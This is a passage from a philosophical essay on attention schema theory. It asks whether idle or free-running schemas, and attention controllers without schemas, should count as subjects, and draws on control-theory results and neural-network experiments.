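The vagueness that Graziano and Webb use to explain why awareness seems intangible also makes attention hard to count. Because signals compete at every stage, a line around one attention process looks like a fiat boundary, such as the one between the hand and the forearm. The hand and forearm are at least parts of a body bounded by skin, but attention has no such outer boundary. In 2024 Graziano even considered a version of his theory in which what is modelled is broader than attention and includes all deep, selective processing in the brain.

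The loop rule uses attention to tell schemas apart, so it also risks becoming circular if we use controllers to decide where attention begins and ends. Suppose someone is hunting for lost keys, and the goal strengthens signals for small metal objects in vision and for jingling in hearing. If we count these two competitions as one attention process because one controller steers both, the rule ends up counting controllers, and we have already seen that two controllers with conflicting goals can send the same combined signal as one.

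The circularity is only partial, because attention doesn't wholly depend on its controller. On Graziano's broad definition, attention includes being captured by a loud bang, which happens without a goal directing it. In this respect attention is like the engineer's weak arm, which was still there when he could barely control it. So there could be an anchor that doesn't depend on control, and there are two plausible candidates.

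Anatomy is the more obvious anchor. We could say that each brain has one attention process, which would be easy to apply and would give the right answer for most people. It would also count two for the twins with a shared trunk. But it would settle disputed cases, such as a split-brain patient, an octopus or the Hogan twins, only by stipulation, because we would first have to decide what counts as one brain. The sensible way to decide that would be to ask how the brain's parts work together. Anatomy also lacks the connection to the attention schema that the body has to the body schema, since the body schema represents the body but the attention schema doesn't represent the brain.

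A shared resource limit is more promising, because competition for limited resources is a large part of attention. An experimenter can look for the limit by making one task harder and seeing whether performance on another gets worse. Suppose reading takes 60 units of a shared supply of 100, which leaves 40 for listening. If a harder text raises reading's share to 80, only 20 are left, and the listener should start missing words. If reading and listening had separate supplies, a harder text would not affect listening. This test needs no information about a schema. To make the test independent of the controller too, the experimenter could measure how much sudden, attention-capturing noises disrupt reading.

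The interference test should use tasks hard enough to reach the limit of attention. People who have lost bodily feedback must at first watch every movement, but later they can walk and talk at the same time. Interference alone would suggest that they went from one attention process to two, but it is much more likely that moving came to need less attention. The test must also measure a limit on attention rather than on the body. Conjoined twins with one pair of legs can't walk in two directions, but only because they share the legs. If a difficult sum in one head doesn't slow down reading in the other, the test counts two attention processes, which is surely the right answer.

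A more serious difficulty is that the brain probably has several limits. Vision and hearing might each have an early limit and then share a later one on what can enter memory or guide a decision. Counting by the early limits would give two attention processes and counting by the later one would give one, so the count again depends on the grain chosen. The theory gives a reason to choose the later limit, because a signal gains its influence over behaviour by winning the overall competition. That choice is better motivated than a choice between arms and fingers. Still, interference comes in degrees, and attention has nothing like the protective schema's steady picture of the body to help settle unclear cases.

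The method therefore carries over to attention in a weaker form. We can count attention schemas by the attention they serve, and identify that attention by its shared limit, at least where processes interfere strongly or not at all. In intermediate cases, which might include the Hogan twins, we can measure how much two processes interfere, but this doesn't settle how many schemas there are.

The dispute over a global body schema also arises for attention. If a shared limit makes vision and hearing constrain each other, much as joints make an arm and a shoulder constrain each other, the brain might manage attention with several local schemas and no overall one. This possibility weakens Graziano's efficiency argument for a single attention schema. It also reveals a difference between two of the counting rules. To apply the schema rule, we would have to decide whether a collection of local models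 is one schema or many. If we count by the attention that the models serve, they belong together for the same reason that an arm schema and a leg schema do.

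## Does a schema count if it does not control attention?

If we count schemas by the attention they serve, we don't count a schema that serves no attention. Under premise 2 of the derivation, it is not even an attention schema, because a schema has to help control the attention it tracks. Three cases test that requirement, and they need different treatment.

An *idle* schema still receives evidence about attention and informs thought and speech, but the controller doesn't use it. The reader who correctly says "I'm distracted by my phone" and stays distracted has an idle schema. A *free-running* schema no longer receives that evidence. It updates from its own last estimate and the controller's commands, and the controller may still use it, so it can influence attention without describing it correctly. A *record* describes attention but isn't part of the system's automatic picture of itself.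 Examples include a log of someone's attention and a diary entry about an afternoon spent distracted by the phone.

### Why an idle schema might count

According to attention schema theory, people believe they are aware because of what the schema depicts and because thought has access to it. A schema that doesn't control attention keeps the same content and the same link to thought. Suppose a surgeon could cut the link from the reader's schema to the controller and leave everything else alone. The schema would still depict a mental hold on the phone, thought would receive the same information, and the reader would say "I'm aware of my phone" for the same reason as before. The reader might soon notice that trying to return to the book doesn't work, and would then have more to say about awareness.

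In 2020, Graziano suggested two signs by which a researcher could recognise an attention schema. The schema should usually vary with attention but sometimes differ from it, and people should be able to think and talk about what it depicts, in terms that sound like attention without the physical details. A schema that does not control attention shows both signs. When Chandaria and colleagues apply the theory to AI systems, they similarly require an attention mechanism and a descriptive model of it. They mention control as the reason brains have such a model, but a system could report what its model contains without using the model for control.

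Experiments so far can't settle this question. Thorat and Chopra review studies that compare how people use information with and without awareness of it. Such studies can show that control of attention is worse without awareness. The idle schema raises the reverse question of whether awareness would survive if control failed. To test that, an experimenter would have to disable control while leaving the schema working.

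### When the schema is wrong

Graziano and Webb also ask whether someone could be aware of a thing without attending to it. Suppose a clock is ticking while a reader attends only to a book. The reader's auditory system registers the ticking, and the brain mistakenly links the attention schema to it. The combined representation, S+A+V, now describes the reader as attending to the clock. Graziano and Webb say that, under their theory, this mistake is enough to make the reader aware of the clock.

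They think this is unlikely for two reasons. Binding separate pieces of information may itself require attention, so the ticking might never become linked to the schema. Unattended signals are also weak, so a person probably couldn't report the ticking even if the link did form. The second reason would make such cases hard to detect, but it wouldn't make them rare. In *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious*, Graziano (2019) wrote that nobody had yet convincingly shown awareness without attention.

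The clock example implies that awareness depends on what the schema depicts, even when the depiction is false. But it gives only limited support for counting a schema that does not control attention, because the mistaken schema is still connected to the controller, which might act to withdraw attention that the clock never had. Graziano and Webb separate awareness from accuracy only for one error in a schema that otherwise works.

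Errors build up in a free-running schema. Without evidence, the reader's schema follows m(t+1) = m(t) + u(t), while attention still follows a(t+1) = a(t) + s(t) + u(t). The control signal *u* cancels when we subtract one equation from the other, so the schema's error changes by *s* at each step. Suppose that noises and stray thoughts push attention 4 points up or down at random every second. Starting from an accurate estimate, the typical error after *n* seconds is 4√n points (strictly, the root-mean-square error, ignoring the limits at 0 and 100). The error is 4 points after one second, 12 after nine seconds and about 31 after a minute. By then the schema is little better than a guess, but there is no particular second at which it stopped describing attention.

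Piefke and colleagues tested something close to a free-running schema. When they made the agent's square move at random, it still started each trial in the same place as the attention window and, like the window, moved down one row at a time. A separate network could work out the window's position from this random square 40% of the time, compared with 61% for the square that the agent had learned to move and 1.6% by chance. So the random square carried a good deal of information about attention, even though the agent had largely lost control of its attention.

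Graziano's remarks about the arm schema leave it unclear whether a free-running schema should count. In 2019 he wrote that a set of signals is an arm schema by definition because it varies with the state of the arm. But he also treats a phantom limb as a model that persists after the arm is gone. The two remarks are compatible if it is enough that a schema normally tracks its object, or did so in the past.

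A thought experiment in the same article supports counting a schema that does not control attention. Graziano imagines a child who barks, crawls and says "I'm a puppy!" Her body schema, eyesight and memories all describe a girl, so she knows she is pretending. If someone rewrote these deeper models to describe a puppy, she would take being a puppy as plain fact, because her brain has only its own information to go on. By the same reasoning, a person whose attention schema had drifted for an hour would still be certain of being aware.

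If a subject is something that takes itself to be aware, a free-running schema therefore seems to be enough for one. But free-running schemas make subjects harder to count. Under premise 3, two schemas that track the same attention and feed the same controller count as one. If both lose their evidence and their contents diverge, neither tracks any attention, so we can't use present attention to decide whether they are still one schema. We would have to go by the attention they used to track, or by something else they share, such as a self-model.

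A model that never had an object is a more extreme case. In 2024 Graziano considered what he calls hard illusionism, the view that the brain's model of consciousness represents nothing real and that people may have learned it from their culture. He thinks this unlikely, because evolution probably wouldn't have shaped brains to spend energy modelling something that doesn't exist. This is a reasonable argument about how a species came to have a model, but it doesn't apply to a schema that tracked attention for forty years and has just lost its evidence.

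### Records

The child can think and say "I'm a puppy", but her deeper, automatic models contradict it until someone rewrites them. Graziano calls such a thought superficial knowledge. A record of attention usually gives someone the same kind of knowledge. Suppose a person with no attention schema wears glasses that measure attention and display "60% book, 40% phone". The person could read this out and be right, but would believe it the way people believe a weather report. The numbers also don't depict attention as an inner hold on things, so the theory gives no reason to think this person would claim to be aware.

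The boundary between records and schemas is less clear in the agent that Wilterson and Graziano built. The grid that serves as its schema contains no predictions about where attention will go next and no information about how attention improves vision. They say that the network would have to learn such things and store them in its connections. The grid alone is therefore only a record. It becomes something more because the network receives it at every step and has learned how it relates to everything else. If the glasses had fed their measurements straight into a person's brain since birth, and the person couldn't help experiencing them as a fact about themselves, it would be fair to call that a schema too.

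### Does a schema need a use?

Graziano's 2020 discussion of caricature offers the best support in his work for excluding idle schemas. He calls m-consciousness a caricature of attention and says that caricatures, by definition, imply a real object, simplify and distort it, and are made for a reason. A model that represented nothing real would fail the first condition, and one that had no effect would seem to fail the third.

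But the passage supports premise 2 only weakly. Graziano says a caricature is "typically put to some kind of use", which allows for exceptions and doesn't require that the use be control. A drawing of a politician is still a caricature when it sits unused in a drawer. The idle schema does have a use, because the reader thinks and talks with it.

A better argument for requiring control is that it distinguishes Abel's own schema from his model of Bill's attention. An idle schema, like the model of Bill, tracks attention without steering it. But the idle schema gets its evidence through connections inside the brain rather than by watching a face, and it links attention to the self-model behind "I". That seems enough to make it the reader's own schema in ordinary cases, though it might not be if a brain also received signals directly from another brain's attention.

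A schema can help predict behavior without controlling attention, as in the example of the dieter. Graziano and Webb extend this use to other animals. Someone on safari who sees a lion paying close attention to them can predict what it might do and should get back in the car.

Thorat and Chopra suggest in their review that a schema might also help people judge how reliable their perceptions are. In a 2011 study, Persaud and colleagues tested GY, a patient with blindsight, and adjusted the images until he was about equally accurate in his normal and blind fields (76% and 79%). He reported seeing the images on 43% of trials in the normal field and 3% in the blind one. After each answer, he could bet on being right or take a coin flip instead. He bet on his answers about equally often in both fields, but his bets matched his accuracy better in the normal field, with a correlation of 0.52 compared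 with 0.30. This finding rests mainly on one patient. Thorat and Chopra leave open whether the same mechanism supports both this kind of judgement and the control of attention. If it does, a schema cut off from the controller could still help a person judge when to trust what they see.

### Schemas that help others predict attention

In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) looked for social uses of a schema. They trained networks with transformer attention, the mechanism in modern chatbots, to sort photographs into two categories, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Some networks also had a schema, which learned to predict the network's own attention. Their training gave a weight of 5% to this prediction and 95% to the sorting.

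The researchers then saved attention patterns from "sending" networks and made a shuffled copy of each. "Receiving" networks, in which only the final layers could still learn, had to tell the real patterns from the shuffled ones. The table shows the average accuracy over 27 measurements in each condition, where guessing would give 50%.

| | Receiver with a schema | Receiver without a schema |
|---|---|---|
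| Sender with a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender without a schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

A schema in the sender raised accuracy by about 22 points on average, and a schema in the receiver raised it by about 6. So the schema mainly made a network's attention easier for others to recognise. The schema made no detectable difference to how well the networks sorted photographs or learned a new pair of categories, which suggests that the networks hadn't just become better learners in general.

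In another experiment, pairs of networks coloured in a picture together. They shared a reward for each newly coloured pixel and lost some of it when both chose the same pixel. Neither knew what the other would choose on that turn. The average reward was 2.04 when both had schemas, 1.91 when one did and 1.76 when neither did. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema learned to colour more and more pixels, while its partner coloured few. Farrell and colleagues infer that the schema made the partner more predictable.

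These schemas weren't idle, so the results are limited as evidence about premise 2. The module that predicted attention also edited it by switching off some of the attention scores, and the patterns the researchers saved from senders with schemas were the edited ones. The editing might have made the patterns easier to recognise, whatever the prediction contributed. Training a network that predicted its attention but couldn't edit it would separate the effects of prediction and editing and directly test an idle schema, but Farrell and colleagues didn't include one. They stress that transformer attention works very differently from attention in the brain.

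The experiments make it more plausible that schemas have social benefits, but they don't show that those benefits would remain if the schemas didn't control attention. The receiver saw only the sender's attention, so the largest benefit didn't come from anyone consulting the sender's schema.

### Present use and origin

Premise 2 can require that a schema helps control attention now, or only that it arose to do so. An idle schema might meet the second requirement. Philosophers disagree in a similar way about what gives a thing its function. Robert Cummins held that a part's function is what it contributes to the abilities of the system containing it. Ruth Millikan held that it is the effect that explains why earlier parts like it survived or were copied. The definition in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* makes control the schema's function, which fits either account.

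Suppose the surgeon disconnects the reader's schema from the controller for one minute. If a schema must control attention at every moment, the reader has no schema during that minute, and the loop rule's count goes from one subject to none and back to one. Yet the reader would later remember the minute quite well, including the failed attempts to return to the book. It is hard to believe that no subject existed during the minute they remember. If a defender instead judged control over a longer period, such as an hour with 59 good minutes, and the cut came at the start, whether there was a subject then would depend on whether the surgeon later repaired the link. The origin account avoids this problem because cutting the link doesn't change the schema's history.

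Suppose someone is born without the link, so their schema never helps to control their attention. It then fails the present-use test throughout their life. On the origin account, whether the schema counts depends on which history matters. If evolutionary history matters and human schemas evolved to control attention, this person's schema inherited that function. If only the person's own learning matters, their schema never acquired it.

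The two cases also differ in how well the controller performs. Wilterson and Graziano found that disabling the schema after their agent had learned the game greatly reduced its performance. In the follow-up by Piefke and colleagues, an agent that lost its square after training scored −0.82 out of a maximum of 4 for tracking the ball, while an agent trained without the square scored −0.39. The first agent probably did worse partly because it had never encountered an empty grid in training. These results show that a controller can come to depend on a schema, but they give no reason to think that the schema depicts something different when the controller stops using it.

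Appealing to evolution creates a further problem, because nobody knows what the schema evolved for. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, a 2021 review, says that the original 2011 version of the theory treated awareness as a kind of social intelligence. If the schema was first used to perceive awareness in others, the control of attention may have come later. But Graziano bases his guess that most mammals and birds have a schema on how well they control their attention, which suggests that control came early. On the origin account, this history could determine whether the person born without the link is a subject.

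Training can also produce a self-model for reasons unrelated to control. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify images or text while predicting the activity of their own inner layers. Training reduced a combined error:

L = w_c L_c + w_s L_s

Here L_c measures mistakes in classification, L_s is the average squared difference between predicted and actual activity, and the two weights set how much each matters. If a neuron's activity is 0.9 and the prediction is 0.5, training can reduce L_s by raising the prediction or lowering the activity. The networks became simpler on two measures of complexity, and therefore easier to predict. No other part of the network used the predictions, and Premakumar and colleagues removed the prediction outputs before measuring complexity.

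The predictions in that study were about general activity inside the network, not attention. But the same method could produce a model of attention that reshaped attention during training without steering it. Such a model would fail both versions of the control requirement, unless one stretched "control" to cover the effects of training.

The table compares these two versions with the view that a schema needs only the right content and some access to it from thought.

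| Does it count as an attention schema? | Must control attention now | Must have arisen to control attention | Content and access are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle for a minute | No | Yes | Yes |
| Idle since birth in a human | No | Depends on evolution | Yes |
| Trained only to produce reports | No | No | Yes |
| A display read like a weather report | No | No | No |

The third row raises the most serious problem for the origin account. Two machines could now be identical in every part even though engineers trained one machine's schema to control attention and later disconnected it, and trained the other's only to answer questions. Both machines would say they are aware because of the same information, yet on the origin account only the first has a schema. Attention schema theory explains a claim of awareness by the information a system has now, so it gives no reason to treat the two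 machines differently. Control may still explain why brains came to have schemas.

The view that content and access are enough needs an amendment for animals. Graziano suggests that many animals have a schema without the higher levels of thought that let people reflect on it. In such an animal, the schema might serve only to steer attention. If we cut its link to the controller, the schema would still change with attention, but nothing in the animal would use it, so it would be no different from Premakumar and colleagues' unread predictions. Premise 2 should therefore require some use of the schema, but not necessarily control. Either the controller or thought has to draw on the schema as a description of the system's own attention. The distracted reader's idle schema meets that condition, unlike the animal's disconnected one.

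## Does an attention controller count if it has no schema?

Under attention schema theory, a controller without a schema adds no subject, however well it steers attention. Graziano and Webb hold that attention alone gives a brain no basis for concluding that it is aware. *Speculations on the Evolution of Awareness* (Graziano, 2014) describes attention as something the brain does and awareness as something the brain knows. A controller without a schema only adds to what the brain does, so it adds a subject only under the attention rule.

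This verdict matters only if an attention controller without a schema can exist, and Graziano's claims about that vary in strength. In 2014 he said that a model is useful for control. In 2015 he and Webb thought the brain almost certainly had one. By 2020 he held that any creature able to direct its own attention must have some kind of schema, or every new stimulus would pull its attention away. In 2024 he wrote more cautiously that the brain "may need" a model of attention. If the 2020 claim is right, every creature that controls its own attention has a schema, so there are no cases for the verdict to apply to.

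Graziano's 2014 article leaves open whether animals ever controlled their attention without a schema. He suggests that animals began to strengthen some signals at the expense of others about half a billion years ago, since crabs and flies do this but the hydra apparently doesn't. Sophisticated top-down control came later, by about 350 million years ago, when the ancestors of birds and mammals diverged. The article's summary lists the internal model as the step after top-down control, but the main text describes the two as evolving together. If the summary has the order right, some animals once directed their attention without a schema.

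### What the good regulator theorem proves

The claim that control requires a model comes from a famous paper, Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), which set out to prove that anything that regulates a system well, including a brain, has to model it. Thorat and Chopra cite the paper when they reconstruct Graziano's argument, though they say only that a controller *can* benefit from a model.

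Conant and Ashby consider the states of a system, S, the regulator's actions, R, and the outcomes, Z. A state and an action together determine an outcome. A regulator is optimal if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, which means that it minimises their entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs. The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator's actions are a function of the system's state, R = h(S).

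Suppose attention starts on its target half the time and one place to the left of it the other half. The controller does nothing when attention is on the target, but when attention is to the left, the controller pushes it one place right 80% of the time and otherwise does nothing. Attention ends up on the target 90% of the time, and the entropy of its final position is about 0.47 bits. If the controller always pushed right when attention was to the left, the entropy would be zero. The proof generalises this example. Whenever one state can lead to two different outcomes, the regulator could lower the entropy by favouring the outcome that is already more likely. An optimal regulator therefore gets a single outcome from each state. If several actions would produce that outcome, the regulator can always choose the same one without raising the entropy, which makes its action a function of the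 state.

That function can be as simple as the rule "if attention is left of the target, push right; if it is right of the target, push left; otherwise do nothing". This rule maps states to actions, so it counts as a model in Conant and Ashby's sense. But a controller that follows it reacts only to where attention is now. It stores no estimate of attention and no record of where attention was, and it predicts nothing.

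The theorem doesn't even show that every good regulator is a model in this thin sense. If two signals both move attention one place right, a controller could choose between them at random. It would do as well as the simple rule, but its actions would not be a function of the state. Conant and Ashby allow for such regulators and call them unnecessarily complex. Evolution produces plenty of unnecessary complexity, so brains could easily be among these exceptions.

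*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports further complaints that "model" and "goodness" are loosely defined and that the proof doesn't clearly establish the claim in the title. The example shows the problem with "goodness". A controller that always left attention one place to the left of the target would have an entropy of zero, so it would count as optimal even though it would prevent the reader from reading.

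### Control that never looks at attention

Conant and Ashby distinguish two kinds of regulation. The distinction matters here because one kind doesn't require any information about attention. A cow's brain contains a centre that produces more heat when the blood cools. This is error control, and it can't work perfectly because the blood has to cool before the centre responds. The cow's skin also senses cold air, so the nervous system can respond before the blood cools. Conant and Ashby call this cause control and consider it more advanced.

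The loop that keeps a reader's attention off a phone uses error control, since the phone has to capture some attention before the controller responds. A cause-controlled version would respond to the phone itself, sending u(t) = −s(t) in the notation of the loop equations. Its correction would cancel each flash, and attention would never move. This controller would do better than the one with a schema, but it would contain information only about the phone.

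However, cause control alone is fragile because its errors add up. Suppose each flash would draw 40 points of attention to the phone, and the controller cancels 90% of that. Each flash then leaves 4 points on the phone. They stay there because nothing detects them, so after ten flashes the phone has 40 points. A brain that relied on this method would need to check attention itself from time to time. That check could be another simple rule, so the need for it is no reason to expect a stored model.

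The *internal model principle*, a family of results in control theory, seems at first to supply the missing reason. According to Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, these results say that a controller that can cope with a class of disturbances does so because it contains a model of whatever causes them. They make "model" precise. System M models system X if every state of X corresponds to a state of M, every state of M is used, and the correspondence survives the passage of time:

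μ(next state of x) = next state of μ(x)

Here μ is the function that matches each state of X to a state of M, and neither system receives any input. Suppose a phone repeats a cycle of dark, red flash, dark, blue flash. A two-state device that alternates between "dark" and "flash" is a model of the phone. The device doesn't distinguish the colours, but if its state matches the phone's now, it will also match at the next step.

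This is a much more demanding notion than Conant and Ashby's, but it doesn't imply that the reader's controller has a model of attention. The principle divides the world into an environment that produces disturbances, a "plant" that the disturbances affect, and a controller. Attention has to be the plant, because the controller changes it and the environment receives no input from the other two. The principle then implies that a controller that copes with the phone's flashes contains a model of the *phone*. Baltieri and colleagues also note that the usual derivation needs several assumptions, one of which they find hard to motivate.

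### When a controller can be said to have beliefs

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that does cover every good regulator. They start with a *good set*, which contains all the combined states of a regulator and its environment in which the regulator is doing its job. The regulator is good if some non-empty part of that set is closed, meaning that once the two are in it they never leave. An observer can then assign a belief to each state of the regulator, namely that the environment is in one of the states that go with it in the closed part:

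ψ(x) = all y such that (x, y) is in the closed part

Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently. A person who held one of them, knew which action the regulator took and saw what its sensors registered could reasonably hold the next belief.

We can apply this to the simple rule by treating attention as the environment. Suppose the controller has three states, "push right", "do nothing" and "push left", and attention is at most one place from its target. The closed part pairs "push right" with attention to the left of the target, "do nothing" with attention on the target, and "push left" with attention to the right. An observer can therefore say that a controller in the "push right" state believes attention is to the left of the target. If this were enough for a schema, Graziano's 2020 claim would be true of every successful controller.

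It would also be true of things that obviously have no schema. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state and holds a door open just by being there. Under their theorem, an observer can attribute to it an unchanging belief that the door is where it should be. They call such models trivial and contrast them with a detective's knowledge, which changes with every clue. Blinkers constrain a horse's attention in roughly the way a doorstop holds a door, and nobody would say that they contain an attention schema.

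Ruling out trivial models isn't enough, because the simple rule's "beliefs" do change with attention. But they depend partly on what an observer chooses to treat as the agent, its boundary and its goal. Virgo and colleagues say that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real, but that a different observer could still attribute different beliefs to the same system. This flexibility is harmless for predicting behaviour but awkward for counting schemas, since two observers who drew the boundaries differently could find one schema or two in the same brain without disagreeing about any physical fact.

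### When a controller has to store a model

A better argument for Graziano's claim comes from an attempt to repair the original theorem. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) complains that a regulator that only copied its input to its output would count as a model, and points out that Conant and Ashby's proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly. In his first repair, the regulator receives only evidence about the state. The best simple regulator then behaves as if it had estimated the state and acted on the estimate, though it needn't have done so. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends this kind of result to cases where chance also affects the outcome.

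Wentworth then gives four conditions under which a regulator must hold a model. The regulator has to make optimal decisions. Information has to arrive in at least two stages, so that the regulator must retain something from the first until the second. The regulator has to store as little as possible while still making optimal decisions. The later information has to be able to set many different tasks, so that any difference in what the regulator knows about the system could affect the best action. Under these conditions, what the regulator stores is equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the state of the system, given the early evidence.

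Suppose attention can be at any of five places in a row, and the controller detects attention's position before the evidence disappears. If the target is always the middle place, the controller needs to store only whether to push left, push right or do nothing, so three memory states are enough. If the target can be any of the five places and is given only after the evidence has gone, three states are too few. For example, if the target is place 4, the controller should do nothing when attention is at place 4 but push left when it is at place 5. The controller therefore has to store where attention is, which takes five states, and this stored position is a simple model of attention that it can use for any target.

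Human attention resembles this second case more than the first. People change goals quickly, and evidence about where their attention has gone is probably patchy. This gives Graziano a good reason to expect a stored model in people, and perhaps in birds and mammals too. But brains aren't optimal, and an animal with one or two fixed goals might manage with a rule. The argument also concerns only what information the controller stores, not whether that information depicts attention as a mental hold on things, which the theory needs in order to explain claims of awareness.

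### Which kind of model a count needs

The table compares four ways of controlling attention by the three senses of "model" that these results use.

| Controller | Acts as a function of attention's state | An observer can attribute beliefs about attention | Stores a description of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule "if left, push right" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cancelling each flash of the phone | No, only of the phone's | Yes, but trivial | No |
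| Blinkers | Yes, but trivially | Yes, but trivial | No |
| Remembering where attention is until a goal arrives | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A count based on attention schema theory needs the last sense. According to the theory, people say they are aware because thought can draw on information that describes attention. A controller that follows a rule produces a command, which describes attention poorly. Suppose the five places and five targets are all equally likely, and the command is "push right" whenever attention is left of the target. Given only that command, the probability that attention is at place 1 is 40%, at place 2 30%, at place 3 20% and at place 4 10%. A system that could report only its commands might say "I need to go right", but it could say little about what it was attending to.

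As with the two loops on a shared processor, the test for a stored description is whether someone could change it by itself and the control signal would respond. The description needn't occupy one place in the brain or have a label. The simple rule has nothing that someone could change in this way except its reading of attention or the command itself.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) makes a related point about consciousness in general. It accepts that good regulation requires a model but notes that a thermostat has a model of room temperature in the theorem's sense, and nobody concludes that it is conscious. Counting only models of attention excludes the thermostat, but not a thermostat-like device that regulates attention. A defender of the theory has to say that such a device has the wrong kind of model, and can then no longer infer a schema from control alone.

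### Attention without awareness in people

Blindsight provided some of the earliest evidence that people can attend to things without being aware of them. Graziano and Webb describe experiments in which a patient directed attention to particular locations in the blind part of his visual field. He did better on visual tasks at those locations, even though he reported seeing nothing there.

The patient was aware of plenty of other things, so on the theory he had a schema, even though his case might look like control without one. The schema may even have correctly represented his attention to the blind locations. To be aware of a stimulus, a brain has to link its model of attention to its representation of the stimulus, and damage to the visual system could prevent that link while leaving the schema working. We could test this by checking whether he knew where he was attending and could move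 his attention away as easily as he moved it there.

Control seems to fail in McCormick's experiment, where people's attention stayed on a cue they hadn't noticed. But on Graziano and Webb's own reading, these people had a schema that missed one stimulus.

There is also a simpler explanation for the failures. The cue both attracted attention and signaled that the target was likely to appear on the other side. Participants who missed the cue didn't know which side to attend to, and even a controller with a perfect schema would have done no better without that information. The controller may therefore have lacked a goal rather than a description of attention.

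The experiment by Tsushima, Sasaki and Watanabe avoids this problem, because the participants' goal was always to identify letters. But a cause-controlled rule with no schema could also explain why motion too faint to notice disrupted them most. Suppose the brain suppresses any distracting signal stronger than 10 units and leaves weaker ones alone. A signal of 20 units is suppressed and doesn't disrupt the task, but a signal of 5 units isn't suppressed and disrupts it a little. The weaker signal is therefore more disruptive, even though the rule doesn't refer to attention.

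Graziano lists *Effects of awareness on the control of attention* (Webb, Kean and Graziano, 2016) among the evidence that the brain has some kind of attention schema. Piefke and colleagues cite it as showing that control suffers when the model of attention is disrupted. But the study was about awareness, as its title indicates, so treating it as evidence about a disrupted model assumes that the theory is true.

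Graziano and Webb extend the argument to social judgements. They describe an experiment in which participants who saw words linked to racial stereotypes too briefly to notice them showed bias afterwards, whether or not they held racist views. When a different task presented stereotypes openly, people with less racist views could hold back biased responses. These results fit the idea that people control their reactions better when they are aware of what causes them. But they concern behaviour rather than attention, and they are even further from showing what would happen without a schema.

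Graziano and Webb admit that these results may seem trivial, since everyone expects to have less control over reactions to things they haven't noticed. They reply that the everyday explanation is circular and that the theory supplies a mechanism. That is an improvement, but rules for responding directly to distractions are mechanisms too. None of these experiments tested a person who could direct attention but had no schema. At most they show a schema failing for one stimulus, so they don't establish whether control is possible without a schema.

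### Controllers without schemas in neural networks

Researchers can remove a schema from an artificial network much more easily than from a person. The networks in these experiments help test what controlling attention requires, whether or not any of them is a subject.

The clearest support for Graziano comes from the agent that Wilterson and Graziano trained to play catch. Without a schema, it hardly learned to steer its attention, even though, as Piefke and colleagues point out, it had a memory bank of what it had seen on earlier steps. A record of past images apparently could not replace a direct record of attention, at least for a network of that size with that much training.

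Piefke and colleagues' version of the game, which removed the memory bank, shows how much the need for a schema depends on the environment. At the middle level of noise, the agent with the movable square earned 1.73 out of 2 for catching the ball, while a similar agent without the square scored −0.84 after about as much training. In that environment, this small network could hardly do without a schema.

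In other environments, the agent could control its attention without a schema. When noise filled every pixel outside the window, revealing the window's position, the agent learned the game in 222 rounds of training instead of 5,797. With no noise at all it needed 379 rounds, and moving the square at random did much less harm there too. Without noise, the agent could always see the ball, and its attention started on the ball. It could probably succeed through cause control alone, by moving its attention whenever the ball moved.

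The two easy environments show that control can be nearly perfect when the schema contributes very little. They don't quite show that an agent can learn control without the square, because all these agents had it during training. Piefke and colleagues add that brains suppress signals outside the focus of attention, which might make the focus easier to detect and a schema less necessary. But real scenes contain salient objects that keep competing for attention, which could make the focus harder to detect.

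Liu and colleagues, in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, compared five designs based on different ideas about how attention relates to awareness.

| Design | How the parts connect |
|---|---|
| 1 | Attention selects information and passes it on, with no other module |
| 2 | A recurrent module processes the scene first, and attention selects from the result |
| 3 | Attention selects first, and the recurrent module processes the selection |
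| 4 | Attention and the recurrent module work side by side |
| 5 | The recurrent module predicts the result of attention and can switch parts of attention off |

A recurrent module is a network that carries information from one step to the next. Only the fifth design has an attention schema. Liu and colleagues tested the designs in a game where a team of agents tries to keep away from ghosts. At each step the team lost one point, plus another for every ghost that any agent could see. Over ten training runs for each design, the fifth did best, both in the original game and in an altered one. But they call the results preliminary and the advantage marginal, so the schema helped these agents but wasn't essential.

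They also tested altered versions of the fifth design. One still predicted attention but couldn't switch any of it off, so its schema was close to idle. Another applied the switches to the agent's actions instead of its attention. In the ghost game, the two best versions were the complete design and one that acted on the prediction of what attention would select. The complete design did best in a second game, where agents cleaned a maze. Both results fit the idea that a description of attention is most useful when something uses it.

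A defender of Graziano's 2020 claim could object that the first design has no attention controller, because training fixes how its attention responds to each scene and nothing separate corrects it afterwards. That description is fair, but the objection would weaken the claim considerably. If attention that training has shaped to serve a goal doesn't count as controlled, then an animal whose attention serves its goals well might not be controlling it either, and good performance would no longer be evidence of a schema.

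More recently, Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, added a module to transformers. The module compresses the network's pattern of attention into a code from a limited codebook, reconstructs the pattern from the code, and adds the result to the original pattern. Training rewards both accurate reconstruction and success at the task, so the codes are a simplified description of attention that also alters it.

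The benefits varied widely. In one experiment, a single network performed two tasks on images of dots, including judging whether clusters formed an equilateral triangle. Its accuracy rose from 78.7% without the module to 96.7% with the best version. On photographs of eyes showing various diseases, the best version raised accuracy only from 83.44% to 83.46%, and the other two lowered it. Language tests showed mostly small improvements, some of them not statistically significant. When trained on a standard set of everyday photographs, the network with the module also did worse on one kind of deliberately misleading image than the network without it.

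The comparison networks had nothing in place of the module, so extra processing could explain some of the gains. More importantly, these networks already did well on many of the tasks. Farrell and colleagues likewise found that a schema made no significant difference to how well their transformers sorted images (p = 0.73). They estimated that their test had only a 6% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they measured, so it can't rule out a small benefit. It would have been much more likely to detect a large benefit, which is what the claim that a controller must have a schema suggests.

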